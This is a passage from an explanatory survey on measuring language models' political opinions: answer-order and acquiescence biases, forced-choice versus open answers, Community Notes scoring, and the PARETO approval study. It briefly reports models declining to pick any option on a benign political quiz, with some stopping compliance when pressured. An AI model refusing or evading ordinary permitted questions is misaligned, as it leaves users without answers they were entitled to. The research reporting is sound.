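Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that Tjuatja's team had tested for acquiescence with only 176 questions, and had turned them into yes/no questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", to which "yes" is an ambiguous reply. Braun repeated the test on five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with almost 38,000 question variants about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the first label was correct, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether it disagreed.

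In English, all five models moved in the opposite direction from people. When a yes/no question replaced the two labels, answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31 to 203 percent. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no" itself, whether it expresses disagreement or agreement.

Braun's counts fit better with a tendency to reject the proposed label. With the neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in English. When asked whether it disagreed with that label, a consistent model would have answered "no" about as often, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. The models leaned toward rejecting the label under both wordings, though the double negative may have caused some of the errors. Legal classification also differs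 from opinion polling, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Newer models still have strong leanings of this kind. In the 2026 study of probability operators, which tested logical inference, some current models leaned heavily toward "yes" and others toward "no". A correction that works for one model could therefore make another's results worse.

### Answer order in newer models

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models. It used the original form of each question and 11 altered forms, and repeated each form 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. All nine models chose an answer more often when it came last than when it came first. *QSTN* (2025) reports that moving an answer to the end of the list made Llama-3.1-8B choose it more than 20 times as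 often.

Larger models gave more stable answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half of the questions after a change, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5 percent on average. Rephrasing the question and reversing the options together reduced stability the most in almost every model. Answers were also less stable on long scales, such as ten-point scales, than on short ones.

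A preference for the last option seems to contradict the preference for A. The two experiments used different models and labels, and later work suggests that there is no general rule. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that the direction of the bias is disputed but its size is well established. In an experiment it cites, GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67 percent of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. Telling a model that the order is random, or having it reason first, does not solve the problem.

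The direction of order effects can even change within one model. Five of the six models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) showed mostly small order effects. The sixth, gpt-5-mini, favored the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions, but the first by up to 15.8 points when it restated its view in open text.

A researcher who tests a model with only one answer order or format could easily mistake the effect of that choice for a resemblance to a particular country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the scale and varying whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15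 countries compared.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found an even larger shift in models meant to represent demographic groups. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, in two ways. The first was to prompt it to answer as, for example, a conservative or a German. The second was OpinionGPT, which gives the model a separate add-on for each group, trained by other researchers on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The team reversed the response scale, then converted the answers back to the original direction to compare them. The reversal moved the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the liberal persona, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The team suspects the effect is this large partly because the base model is small.

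Some overall results change little after a reversal. In *Stance Drift* (2026), which examines how AI changes the stance of people's messages, the main score moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. This does not show that individual answers were stable, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's previous survey answers also influence its later ones, and that the effect differs between models, releases and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

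### Forced choice and open answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how language models respond when they don't have to choose from a list of options. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

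The team first showed ten models the four options without insisting on an answer. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the model that did so most often, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one only 76 percent of the time. The team read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. Of these, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides, 22 percent gave arguments for one side, and 6 percent were refusals to answer. Demanding a choice worked on some models but not others. Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

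Small changes in wording also reversed answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such variants, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The changes in wording moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

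Finally, the team removed the options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write, for example, a blog post about each proposition. GPT-4 then classified the posts, matching human judgments at least 99 percent of the time. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed under multiple choice but mostly disagreed in open text. No proposition moved the other way, so the shift could reflect either a change of political position or a general tendency to disagree in open text. The open prompts also still forced a choice, because they required a clear stance. Even with that requirement, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10 when the wording changed.

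Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same quiz to eight newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features for each condition. On average, most models were on the libertarian left, so that lean does not depend on a single option order or wording. But how far they leaned depended considerably on the language, the instructions and the answer format. Having the model write an answer first and then classify it also changed the result.

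Debevc's team also worked out the quiz's hidden scoring rules. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian), which makes it look clearly authoritarian. Averaging over reversed options and labels brings its score to zero, which makes it look moderate. The smallest model in the study got the same score as a model that ignores the content would.

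Forced choice can also create preferences where a model would otherwise show none. Earlier researchers had asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues added an option for indifference, the main findings did not replicate.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting a model to simulate survey respondents' answers, using ten open models and 32 million simulated responses to American and German surveys. They measured how well each method's answers agreed when they reversed the options or added letters to them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the largest models, using the probabilities of the first word or symbol, the kind of measurement used for OpinionQA, scored 0.27. Using software to restrict the model to one of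 the valid options scored 0.74, and having the model write freely and then classify its own answer scored 0.76. In the smallest models, no method scored above 0.34.

Stable answers aren't necessarily accurate. Having the model write out a probability for each option produced the distributions closest to people's, with an agreement score of 0.60. Reasoning before answering did not consistently help. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, on OpinionQA questions, that reasoning mattered less than the answer format, and that answers on two-point scales matched people's much worse than answers on scales with four or more points.

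### Matching totals and matching combinations

A model can match the public's split on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the public supports stricter gun control and half supports legal abortion. The same half could support both while the other half supports neither, or everyone could support exactly one of the two. The totals are the same in both cases, so a model that splits 50 to 50 on each question gets a perfect opinion-matching score whichever way the public is divided.

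Williams and colleagues tested whether their two kinds of demographic model reproduced such combinations. For each of ten groups, including liberals, women and Latin Americans, they calculated the average answer to each of 175 World Values Survey questions. They then measured how strongly the average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups, and correlated the models' pattern with the human one. The patterns from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.999, while randomly shuffled data gave −0.004.

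Persona prompts scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090, so both captured very little of the real pattern. OpinionGPT matched the totals better, with an average distance of 0.198 from people's answers, compared with 0.219 for persona prompts. A researcher who looked only at totals would have chosen OpinionGPT, even though it was worse at combinations. When the team grouped the questions into 12 topics, the gap on combinations widened, with persona prompts at 0.240 and OpinionGPT at −0.018.

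These results come from one small model, and the correlations are between group averages, not individuals' answers. The team asked each question separately, so no simulated individual answered more than one question. Larger models may do better, but a high score on separate questions would not show that.

### Reading an opinion-matching score

Each of the usual precautions deals with a different error.

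| Precaution | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over option orders and labels | A false lean toward whatever is first, last or labelled A | Answers that ignore the content and now look evenly divided |
| Using several wordings | Dependence on a single phrase | Dependence on the set of wordings chosen |
| Letting the model answer openly | Effects of the list of options | Effects of the prompt, and errors in classifying the text |
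| Reporting the score of a uniform guess for each group | Undeserved credit for spreading answers out | Uncertainty about why a model did worse than the guess |

Researchers should combine the first precaution with the last, because averaging over orders can raise a model's score without making its answers more informative about the public. In the earlier example of a question with four options, a model that always picked the first one scored 0.67 on OpinionQA's formula. If it picks the first option whatever the order, averaging over all orders spreads its answers evenly across the four options, and its score rises to 0.83.

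The uniform guess needs a separate score for each group. A model that splits 65 to 35 scores 0.90 with the group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.85 with the group that splits 80 to 20. Its answers are closer to the first group's, but a uniform guess would have scored 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, so the model did better than guessing only for the second group.

No precaution guarantees that a model has a stable opinion. If it agrees under one wording and disagrees under another, the average describes its behavior over those prompts, and a different set could give a different average. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them and limiting claims to that setting. Better prompting also can't show how answers combine if the score treats every question separately. And when a model usually replies to a disputed question by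 setting out both sides, its reply fits none of the poll's answer options.

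## Combining the approval of several groups into one score

People on each side of a dispute can rate an answer even when it fits none of a poll's options. Each answer then has one approval figure per group, and researchers must combine these figures into a single score to rank answers or models. Several formulas are in use, and two of them can produce opposite rankings of the same answers.

Stray and colleagues allow a single group's approval to be measured as either the percentage of its members who approve or their average rating. In their own study they used the average, scoring the five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If half of a group strongly approves and half strongly disapproves, the average is 0.5 and 50 percent approve. If everyone picks the middle step, the average is still 0.5, but nobody approves.

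### Averages, minimums and equal approval

In this invented example, two groups rate their approval of three answers from 0 to 1. The pooled means are for two rater pools, one with 80 percent of its raters from group 1 and the other with 20 percent.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled mean, 80/20 | Pooled mean, 20/80 | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
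| B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The pooled mean is the average over all raters, whichever group they belong to. If s₁ and s₂ are the groups' approval figures and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of raters, then:

pooled mean = (n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

This score depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit. When group 1 supplies 80 percent of the raters, the answers rank A, C, B. When it supplies 20 percent, they rank B, C, A, although nobody has changed their mind about any answer. A comes first when group 1 makes up more than about 43 percent of the pool, C comes first between about 27 and 43 percent, and B comes first below about 27 percent.

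The equal-weight mean avoids this by averaging within each group first:

equal-weight mean = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

It ranks the answers A, C, B regardless of group size. But strong approval from one group can make up for weak approval from the other, so A comes first even though its approval in group 2 is only 0.40.

Minimum approval is the approval of the least satisfied group:

minimum approval = the smaller of s₁ and s₂

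This reverses the order to B, C, A. Raising group 1's approval of A from 0.90 to 1.00 would not change A's score, because group 2's 0.40 would still be the lowest.

Stray and colleagues use a fourth rule, which has two steps. They first find the Pareto frontier, the answers for which no alternative raises one group's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the answer with the most nearly equal approval:

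maximum equal approval = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂

All three answers in the table are on the frontier, and B has the smallest gap. The first step matters because equality alone is easy to achieve. An answer that both groups rate at 0.45 has no gap, but the rule excludes it because both groups rate B higher. For the same reason, a model can't do well just by refusing to answer. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no political slant and still get less approval than a real answer could.

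Stray and colleagues show that if the frontier is an unbroken curve, with some answers that favor each side, it crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. The smallest difference, the ratio closest to one and the highest minimum all select that point. With only a handful of answers, these measures can select different ones. Suppose groups 1 and 2 rate one answer 0.50 and 0.56, and another 0.65 and 0.55. Both answers are on the frontier. The first has the smaller gap, 0.06 against 0.10, but the second has the higher minimum, and group 1 rates it 0.15 higher while group 2 rates it only 0.01 lower. Minimum approval seems the more sensible rule here. Stray and colleagues used the difference in their main analysis and found that the ratio and the minimum gave similar results on their data.

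Maximum equal approval also depends on which other answers are available. If someone wrote a new answer that the groups rated 0.66 and 0.60, it would replace B on the frontier, despite having a slightly larger gap. B's own ratings would not change. A developer can therefore use the rule to choose among answers to one prompt, but it doesn't give each answer a score that stays fixed when other answers are added.

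### The Community Notes model

The formulas so far require researchers to know which group each rater belongs to. Community Notes, the note-rating system on X (formerly Twitter), does without this information because its software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, with 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" in the current version. The software then looks for values that predict all of these ratings as well as possible:

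predicted rating = global term + rater leniency + item intercept + (rater factor × item factor)

The global term measures how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and leniency measures how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor is the rater's position on a line of disagreement. It is a latent factor, meaning that the software infers it from ratings and not from what people say about themselves. The item factor is the note's position on the same line. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, warn that the signs are arbitrary, so a positive factor doesn't mean left or right.

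A note's score is its item intercept, the part of its rating left after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. The formula is not specific to notes, so researchers could apply it to ratings of AI answers.

This can be pictured as a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their approval up the side. After subtracting leniency, the software fits a straight line for each item. The line's slope is the item factor, and its height where the viewpoint is zero is the intercept. An item that one side likes and the other dislikes has a steep line, while an item that both sides like has a high, flat one.

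Goyal and colleagues explain that the software subtracts the predicted effects of leniency and viewpoint from each rating and averages what is left, counting every rater equally. Approval from the side expected to approve raises the score little because most of it is subtracted. The formula gives no extra weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree, although people often describe the method that way. For example, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) write in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that positive ratings from such raters carry more weight.

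### What the intercept measures

In a simple case, one can work out exactly how the intercept relates to the two groups' approval. Suppose that everyone in group 1 has a factor of +1 and everyone in group 2 has a factor of −1, that everyone rates every item, and that there are no penalties (which the next part explains). Let L₁ and L₂ stand for the global term plus the average leniency in each group. The model can then fit both groups' approval exactly:

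s₁ = L₁ + intercept + item factor

s₂ = L₂ + intercept − item factor

Adding the two lines removes the item factor, and halving the result gives:

intercept = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2 − (L₁ + L₂) ÷ 2

The last term is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In this case the intercept is the equal-weight mean minus a constant. It ranks the three answers A, C, B, the reverse of the order that minimum approval gives. A high enough rating from one side can make up for a low one from the other, even though people think of Community Notes as requiring agreement from both sides.

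Survey results from the system's early days fit this. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes that scored well on the intercept to Twitter users outside the program. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Some of these notes scored too low for public display, so the displayed ones may have done better. The intercept still improved on the old 84 percent rule. In an earlier survey, Republicans rated the notes it selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than those from the comparison methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

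The sizes of the groups don't appear in the derivation. With factors fixed at +1 and −1, a pool of 80 and 20 would give the same intercepts as a pool of 50 and 50. But the software has to estimate the factors, and ratings alone can't determine where zero is on the line of viewpoints. If one adds a number c to every rater's factor and subtracts c × item factor from each item's intercept, every predicted rating stays the same:

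(intercept − c × item factor) + (rater factor + c) × item factor = intercept + rater factor × item factor

On the graph, this moves the zero point sideways. The lines stay where they are, but their heights at zero change, most of all for steep lines. The ranking of the items may change too, so the method needs a fixed zero point.

The penalties cause this because the model's loss, the total that the software minimizes, includes the squares of the rater factors, and these squares are smallest when the factors average zero over all raters. In a pool of 80 and 20, with the groups still two units apart, that puts the 80 raters at +0.4 and the other 20 at −1.6, so zero is now much closer to the larger group. The intercepts of A, B and C become their pooled means, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.67, minus a constant. If group 1 had supplied only 20 raters, the order would have been B, C, A.

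This is a limiting case, in which the penalty on rater factors alone determines the zero point. The loss also penalizes the squares of the item intercepts, which pushes the zero point toward wherever those intercepts are smallest. If every item that leans one way is matched by an equally good one that leans the other way, this second penalty pushes the zero point toward the midpoint between the groups, and the intercept falls somewhere between the equal-weight mean and the pooled mean. If the items are lopsided, it could fall elsewhere. An unbalanced pool of raters can therefore pull the intercept toward the larger group, but the formula alone doesn't show by how much.

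An unbalanced pool can also distort the score if the software underestimates an item's slant, as it tends to do when it has few ratings. Answer A, for example, has 80 raters at +1 and 20 at −1, and its true item factor is 0.25. If the software subtracts the right amount for viewpoint, the remaining ratings average 0.65, the equal-weight mean. If it wrongly estimates the slant as zero, it subtracts nothing and the average is 0.80, the pooled mean. New raters cause a related problem. Goyal and colleagues note that the software treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes, so a newcomer's partisan rating can be counted as a judgment of quality.

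### Penalties, thresholds and few ratings

Without penalties, the software could easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. When Wojcik and colleagues developed the model, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer. They kept only notes with at least 5 ratings and raters with at least 10, and then minimized:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squares of the global term, leniencies and item intercepts) + 0.03 × (squares of the rater and item factors)

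The penalty on intercepts is five times as large as the penalty on factors because the team thought that showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. The larger penalty makes the software explain ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose only raters with a factor of +1 have rated a note, and they rate it 0.60 higher than their leniency predicts. The intercept and the item factor could split this 0.60 in any proportion, but the total penalty is smallest when the item factor gets five times as much as the intercept, so the intercept is at most 0.10. To score higher, the note needs good ratings from the other side too. Bridging in Community Notes comes largely from this requirement. Once both sides have rated a note many times, the score behaves like an average again.

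A note becomes public if its intercept is at least 0.40. It is labeled "not helpful" at −0.08 or below and "needs more ratings" in between. In the original version, the software then removed raters who had agreed with these provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with some people who had written poor notes, and fitted the model again. This excluded roughly half of all raters and ratings, so the published scores came from raters who already leaned toward consensus. X now also requires, among other things, that a note's item factor be between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps out the most one-sided notes.

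The penalty also lowers the scores of good notes that have few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated the size of this effect for the current system. If a note has k ratings, and r is the average amount by which they exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict, then:

intercept = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

This is the average each note would get if it started with about nine extra ratings that exactly matched the prediction. Laprevotte calls these "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness. They differ from nine "not helpful" votes, which would lower the score much more. They pull every score toward zero, so a note rated worse than predicted gets a higher score than it would without them.

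To see the effect on the three answers, suppose that the global term and leniency add up to 0.20, and that the two groups supply equal numbers of raters with factors of +1 and −1. With unlimited ratings, A would have an intercept of 0.45, C 0.425 and B 0.40. Answer A would reach 0.40 after 72 ratings and C after 144. B would get ever closer to 0.40 without reaching it, although it has the highest minimum approval. (The real model sets its own scale for factors, so A's slant of 0.25 can't be compared with X's limit of 0.5.)

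Laprevotte found many real notes in this position. In a reconstruction of X's main model, 529,847 notes met every other condition but had too low an intercept. Of these, 178,783 would eventually have passed if they had kept getting ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no more ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

Even a favorable rating can lower a note's score. If the software predicts that a generous rater will give 0.8 and the rater gives 1, the rating is only 0.2 above the prediction, which lowers the average for a note with an intercept of 0.40. Laprevotte proposes a rule without this flaw. It counts support and opposition separately on each side of the line of viewpoints, and publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong in every respect as that of several notes X has already published. In a test on past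 data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes. Among raters who were shown notes at random, 85.8 percent of the "helpful" or "not helpful" ratings for these notes were "helpful". This is close to the 86.5 percent for notes that only X's system published, but below the 90.8 percent for all of X's published notes.

More ratings don't always stabilize a note's score, because displaying the note changes who rates it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2 percent later lost their "helpful" status. After a note was displayed, raters with views like its author's tended to add favorable ratings, and raters with opposing views tended to add unfavorable ones. This problem shouldn't arise in an AI study where researchers assign answers to raters at random.

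### Noise, small groups and additional groups

Researchers estimate each group's approval from a sample, and random sampling error affects the formulas differently. An average is about as likely to come out too high as too low, but a minimum tends to come out too low, because a group whose sample happens to give unusually low ratings is more likely to set the score.

This bias is greatest when the groups truly approve equally. Suppose 25 people from each group rate each of the three answers, either approving or not. The true minimums of B and C are 0.58 and 0.55, but their estimated minimums would both average about 0.54, so the difference between B and C almost disappears. A's estimate would still average 0.40, because the groups' approval rates for A are so far apart that chance rarely changes which one is lower. The bias therefore mostly lowers the scores of balanced answers, which minimum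 approval is supposed to reward.

The bias grows as groups are added. If the true approval is 0.60 in every group and each has 25 raters, the expected minimum is about 0.54 with two groups and 0.45 with ten. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare minimums across studies with different numbers of groups or raters without correcting for this bias. Sampling noise also affects maximum equal approval, because it can remove a good answer from the frontier or make an answer with uneven approval look balanced.

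A small group's ratings are also less certain. With 20 raters, an approval figure near 0.60 has a typical error of about 0.11, twice as much as with 80. The pooled mean gives the smaller group little weight, so neither its errors nor its actual opinions affect the score much. In an equal-weight mean, each of the 20 raters counts as much as four of the 80. Under minimum approval, those 20 people may decide the whole score, which strongly protects a minority but also gives a few careless or dishonest raters a lot of power.

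The Community Notes intercept gives no named group a veto, but a few people can still sway which notes are published. In Laprevotte's simulations of attacks on X's system, one established account could keep 24.4 percent of targeted notes from being published. Adding Laprevotte's rule reduced this to 5.6 percent, but five accounts acting together could then get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 percent. Goyal and colleagues instead weight raters by how well their ratings track a note's estimated quality once viewpoint is removed. On widely rated notes, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. The true quality of these notes is unknown, so the test measures accuracy against the models' estimates from more ratings.

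With more than two groups, the results also depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Suppose they split group 2 into two halves with identical opinions. Group 2's views then make up two-thirds of the equal-weight mean instead of half. The scores of A, B and C become 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60, so C moves from second place to first and A from first to last. Minimum approval stays the same, apart from the extra noise. But if the two halves had different opinions, the minimum could fall a long way, and with enough subgroups, at least one will almost always dislike an answer.

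To use maximum equal approval with three or more groups, researchers must also decide how to measure the gap between them. They could use, for example, the difference between the highest and lowest approval figures or the average distance from the mean. Stray and colleagues allow for such extensions, and also for people who would prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side.

The intercept doesn't require a list of groups, but it can mislead when approval doesn't follow a straight line across the factor. Suppose three equally large groups have factors of −1, 0 and +1, and approve of an answer at 0.80, 0.20 and 0.80. Without penalties, the best straight line is flat at 0.60, so the intercept is the same as for an answer that all three groups rate at 0.60, even though the middle group dislikes this one. The software can also miss disagreements along a different dimension, and *Two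 Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's official model still uses only one dimension.

### The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used both minimum approval and the Community Notes model in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could make together. More than 100 people took part. The organizers counted Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three separate groups, because they feared that using only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, would marginalize Palestinian citizens of Israel.

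Participants wrote statements in reply to questions such as what to demand of world leaders, and voted on some of the statements others had written. Nobody could vote on all of them, so software predicted the missing votes. The team then picked the statements whose lowest agreement across the groups was above a threshold.

But they worried about relying on this list alone. They had also divided participants by age, gender, religiosity and other traits, and with so many subgroups, the minimum could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict just because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would disagree. So they made a second list with the Community Notes model. They counted votes as +1 or −1 and kept statements whose item factor was close to 0 and whose intercept was close to 2. Unlike the intercept alone, this measure lowers a statement's rank for any slant.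 They then combined the lists, so a statement needed to pass only one of the tests.

Language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the lists into a few well-worded statements, which local language experts and representatives of the different sides reviewed. At the end, every participant voted on every statement, so the team could count votes directly instead of estimating them. Since the sides had different numbers of participants, the team used only scores that don't depend on group size. One was again the minimum. Another was a form of equal-weight mean for rankings. A statement gets 1 point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. The team averaged these points within each group and then across the groups.

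At least 90 percent of each group agreed with each of the five demands to world leaders, and at least 84 percent of each group agreed with each of five messages to people in the region. The participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so these figures are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. The project also did not compare the two methods under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show which was better at finding common ground.

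The votes show that the most widely accepted statement isn't always the one people care about most. Among the messages to people in the region, recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest minimum approval across groups, 96 percent, but came fourth when participants ranked the messages. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion came second in that ranking but had the lowest minimum, 84 percent, so a rule that kept only the messages with the highest minimums would have dropped it first.

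Konya and colleagues also warn that methods based only on agreement may favor bland statements, because people on different sides agree more easily on something vague than on a specific proposal. All the formulas in this section have this weakness to some degree because they use only approval. It is probably worst for minimum approval and maximum equal approval, where one group's strong approval doesn't raise an answer's score if another group is lukewarm. Averages do count that strong approval, but they also reward answers like A that please one side at the other's expense. Konya and colleagues suggest measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with its bridging score. For AI answers, raters may do part of this check themselves, since someone who asked a real question can disapprove of a reply with almost no content.

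## Large rating studies of AI answers on political issues

Two large American studies asked people to rate what language models write about politics. Stray and colleagues asked whether people on each side of an issue approved of an answer. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked which party an answer seemed to favor. Both teams tested default responses, which models write without being told to take a side or to balance sides. Both found that most models lean liberal, but they disagree about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

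### The PARETO experiment

For their PARETO dataset, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, such as abortion, deportation, the death penalty and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue they wrote one question with two positions, worded much like established polls. They collected ten prompts per issue from Reddit. Two were neutral and eight were mildly or strongly charged, four on each side. "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" counts as mildly against affirmative action. They lightly edited the posts, for instance to turn a comment into a question, and had to write only one of the 200 prompts themselves.

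Each prompt received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. Two of these argued for opposite sides and stated their arguments as facts, without phrases such as "supporters say". The third was a balanced answer, in which GPT-5.4 condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, between an opening and a closing that took no side. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers. The team switched off reasoning in all the models. It also removed bold type and headings so that raters would react to the content and not the layout.

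The 7,434 participants each saw four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they stated their position, read a prompt and one randomly chosen answer to it, and rated seven statements. Five statements were about the answer, and two were about whether they trusted the AI and would use it. Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The study produced 29,736 evaluations of answers and 208,152 individual ratings.

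### Approval from each side

The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". To combine the issues, Stray and colleagues labeled one position on each issue as more liberal, so "liberals" are the people who took that position on that issue. The minimum is the lower of the two sides' figures on each issue, averaged over the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservatives | Liberals | Average minimum | Issues on the Pareto frontier |
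|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 7 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 15 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 10 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 17 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 14 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 17 |

The balanced answers scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. These figures are average ratings, not percentages of people who approved, and they are a little below 0.75, the score for "agree". Both sides gave this modest approval to the same text while disagreeing about abortion or guns. Under the maximum equal approval rule, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer won on more than three.

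One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they supported and below 0.50 with the other side. Each side rated balanced answers only about 0.06, or 8 percent, lower than answers that agreed with them. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that people might use a balanced model. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services.

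Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side, reasoning that the balanced answers gave each side one paragraph. But they also say that GPT might have picked weaker arguments for one side, which could account for part of the drops.

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best types reached 0.70 with both on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. On these two issues, most default responses were more popular with conservatives, although four of the five models leaned liberal overall.

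### Small gaps and high approval

Grok's default responses had almost no average lean, with ratings of 0.60 from conservatives and 0.61 from liberals, but were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue. GPT's had the largest lean of the five models, 0.12 toward liberals, but were on the frontier for 15 issues. Conservatives also gave GPT's responses 0.60, so Grok's ratings were more even only because liberals rated its responses lower than GPT's. On average, both sides rated Claude's and Gemini's default responses higher than Grok's.

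Grok's leans on single issues were larger than its small average lean. Its responses were more popular with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. The table gives a rough estimate of the typical gap. On any issue, the gap is the sum of the two sides' figures minus twice the lower one, so Grok's average gap is 0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.08 for Claude, 0.09 for Gemini, 0.12 for GPT and 0.03 for the balanced answers. Rounding in the published figures could change each result by up to 0.02. Grok was about as lopsided as Claude or Gemini on a typical issue, but its leans went in both directions and canceled out.

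Pleasing one side very much is often enough to put an answer on the frontier, so a place there is also weak evidence of broad approval. The one-sided answers were on the frontier for 14 and 17 issues, even though the opposing side rated them below 0.50. GPT's default responses reached it mainly because liberals liked them. By minimum approval, they ranked third among the five defaults, behind Claude's and Gemini's.

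### How precise the figures are

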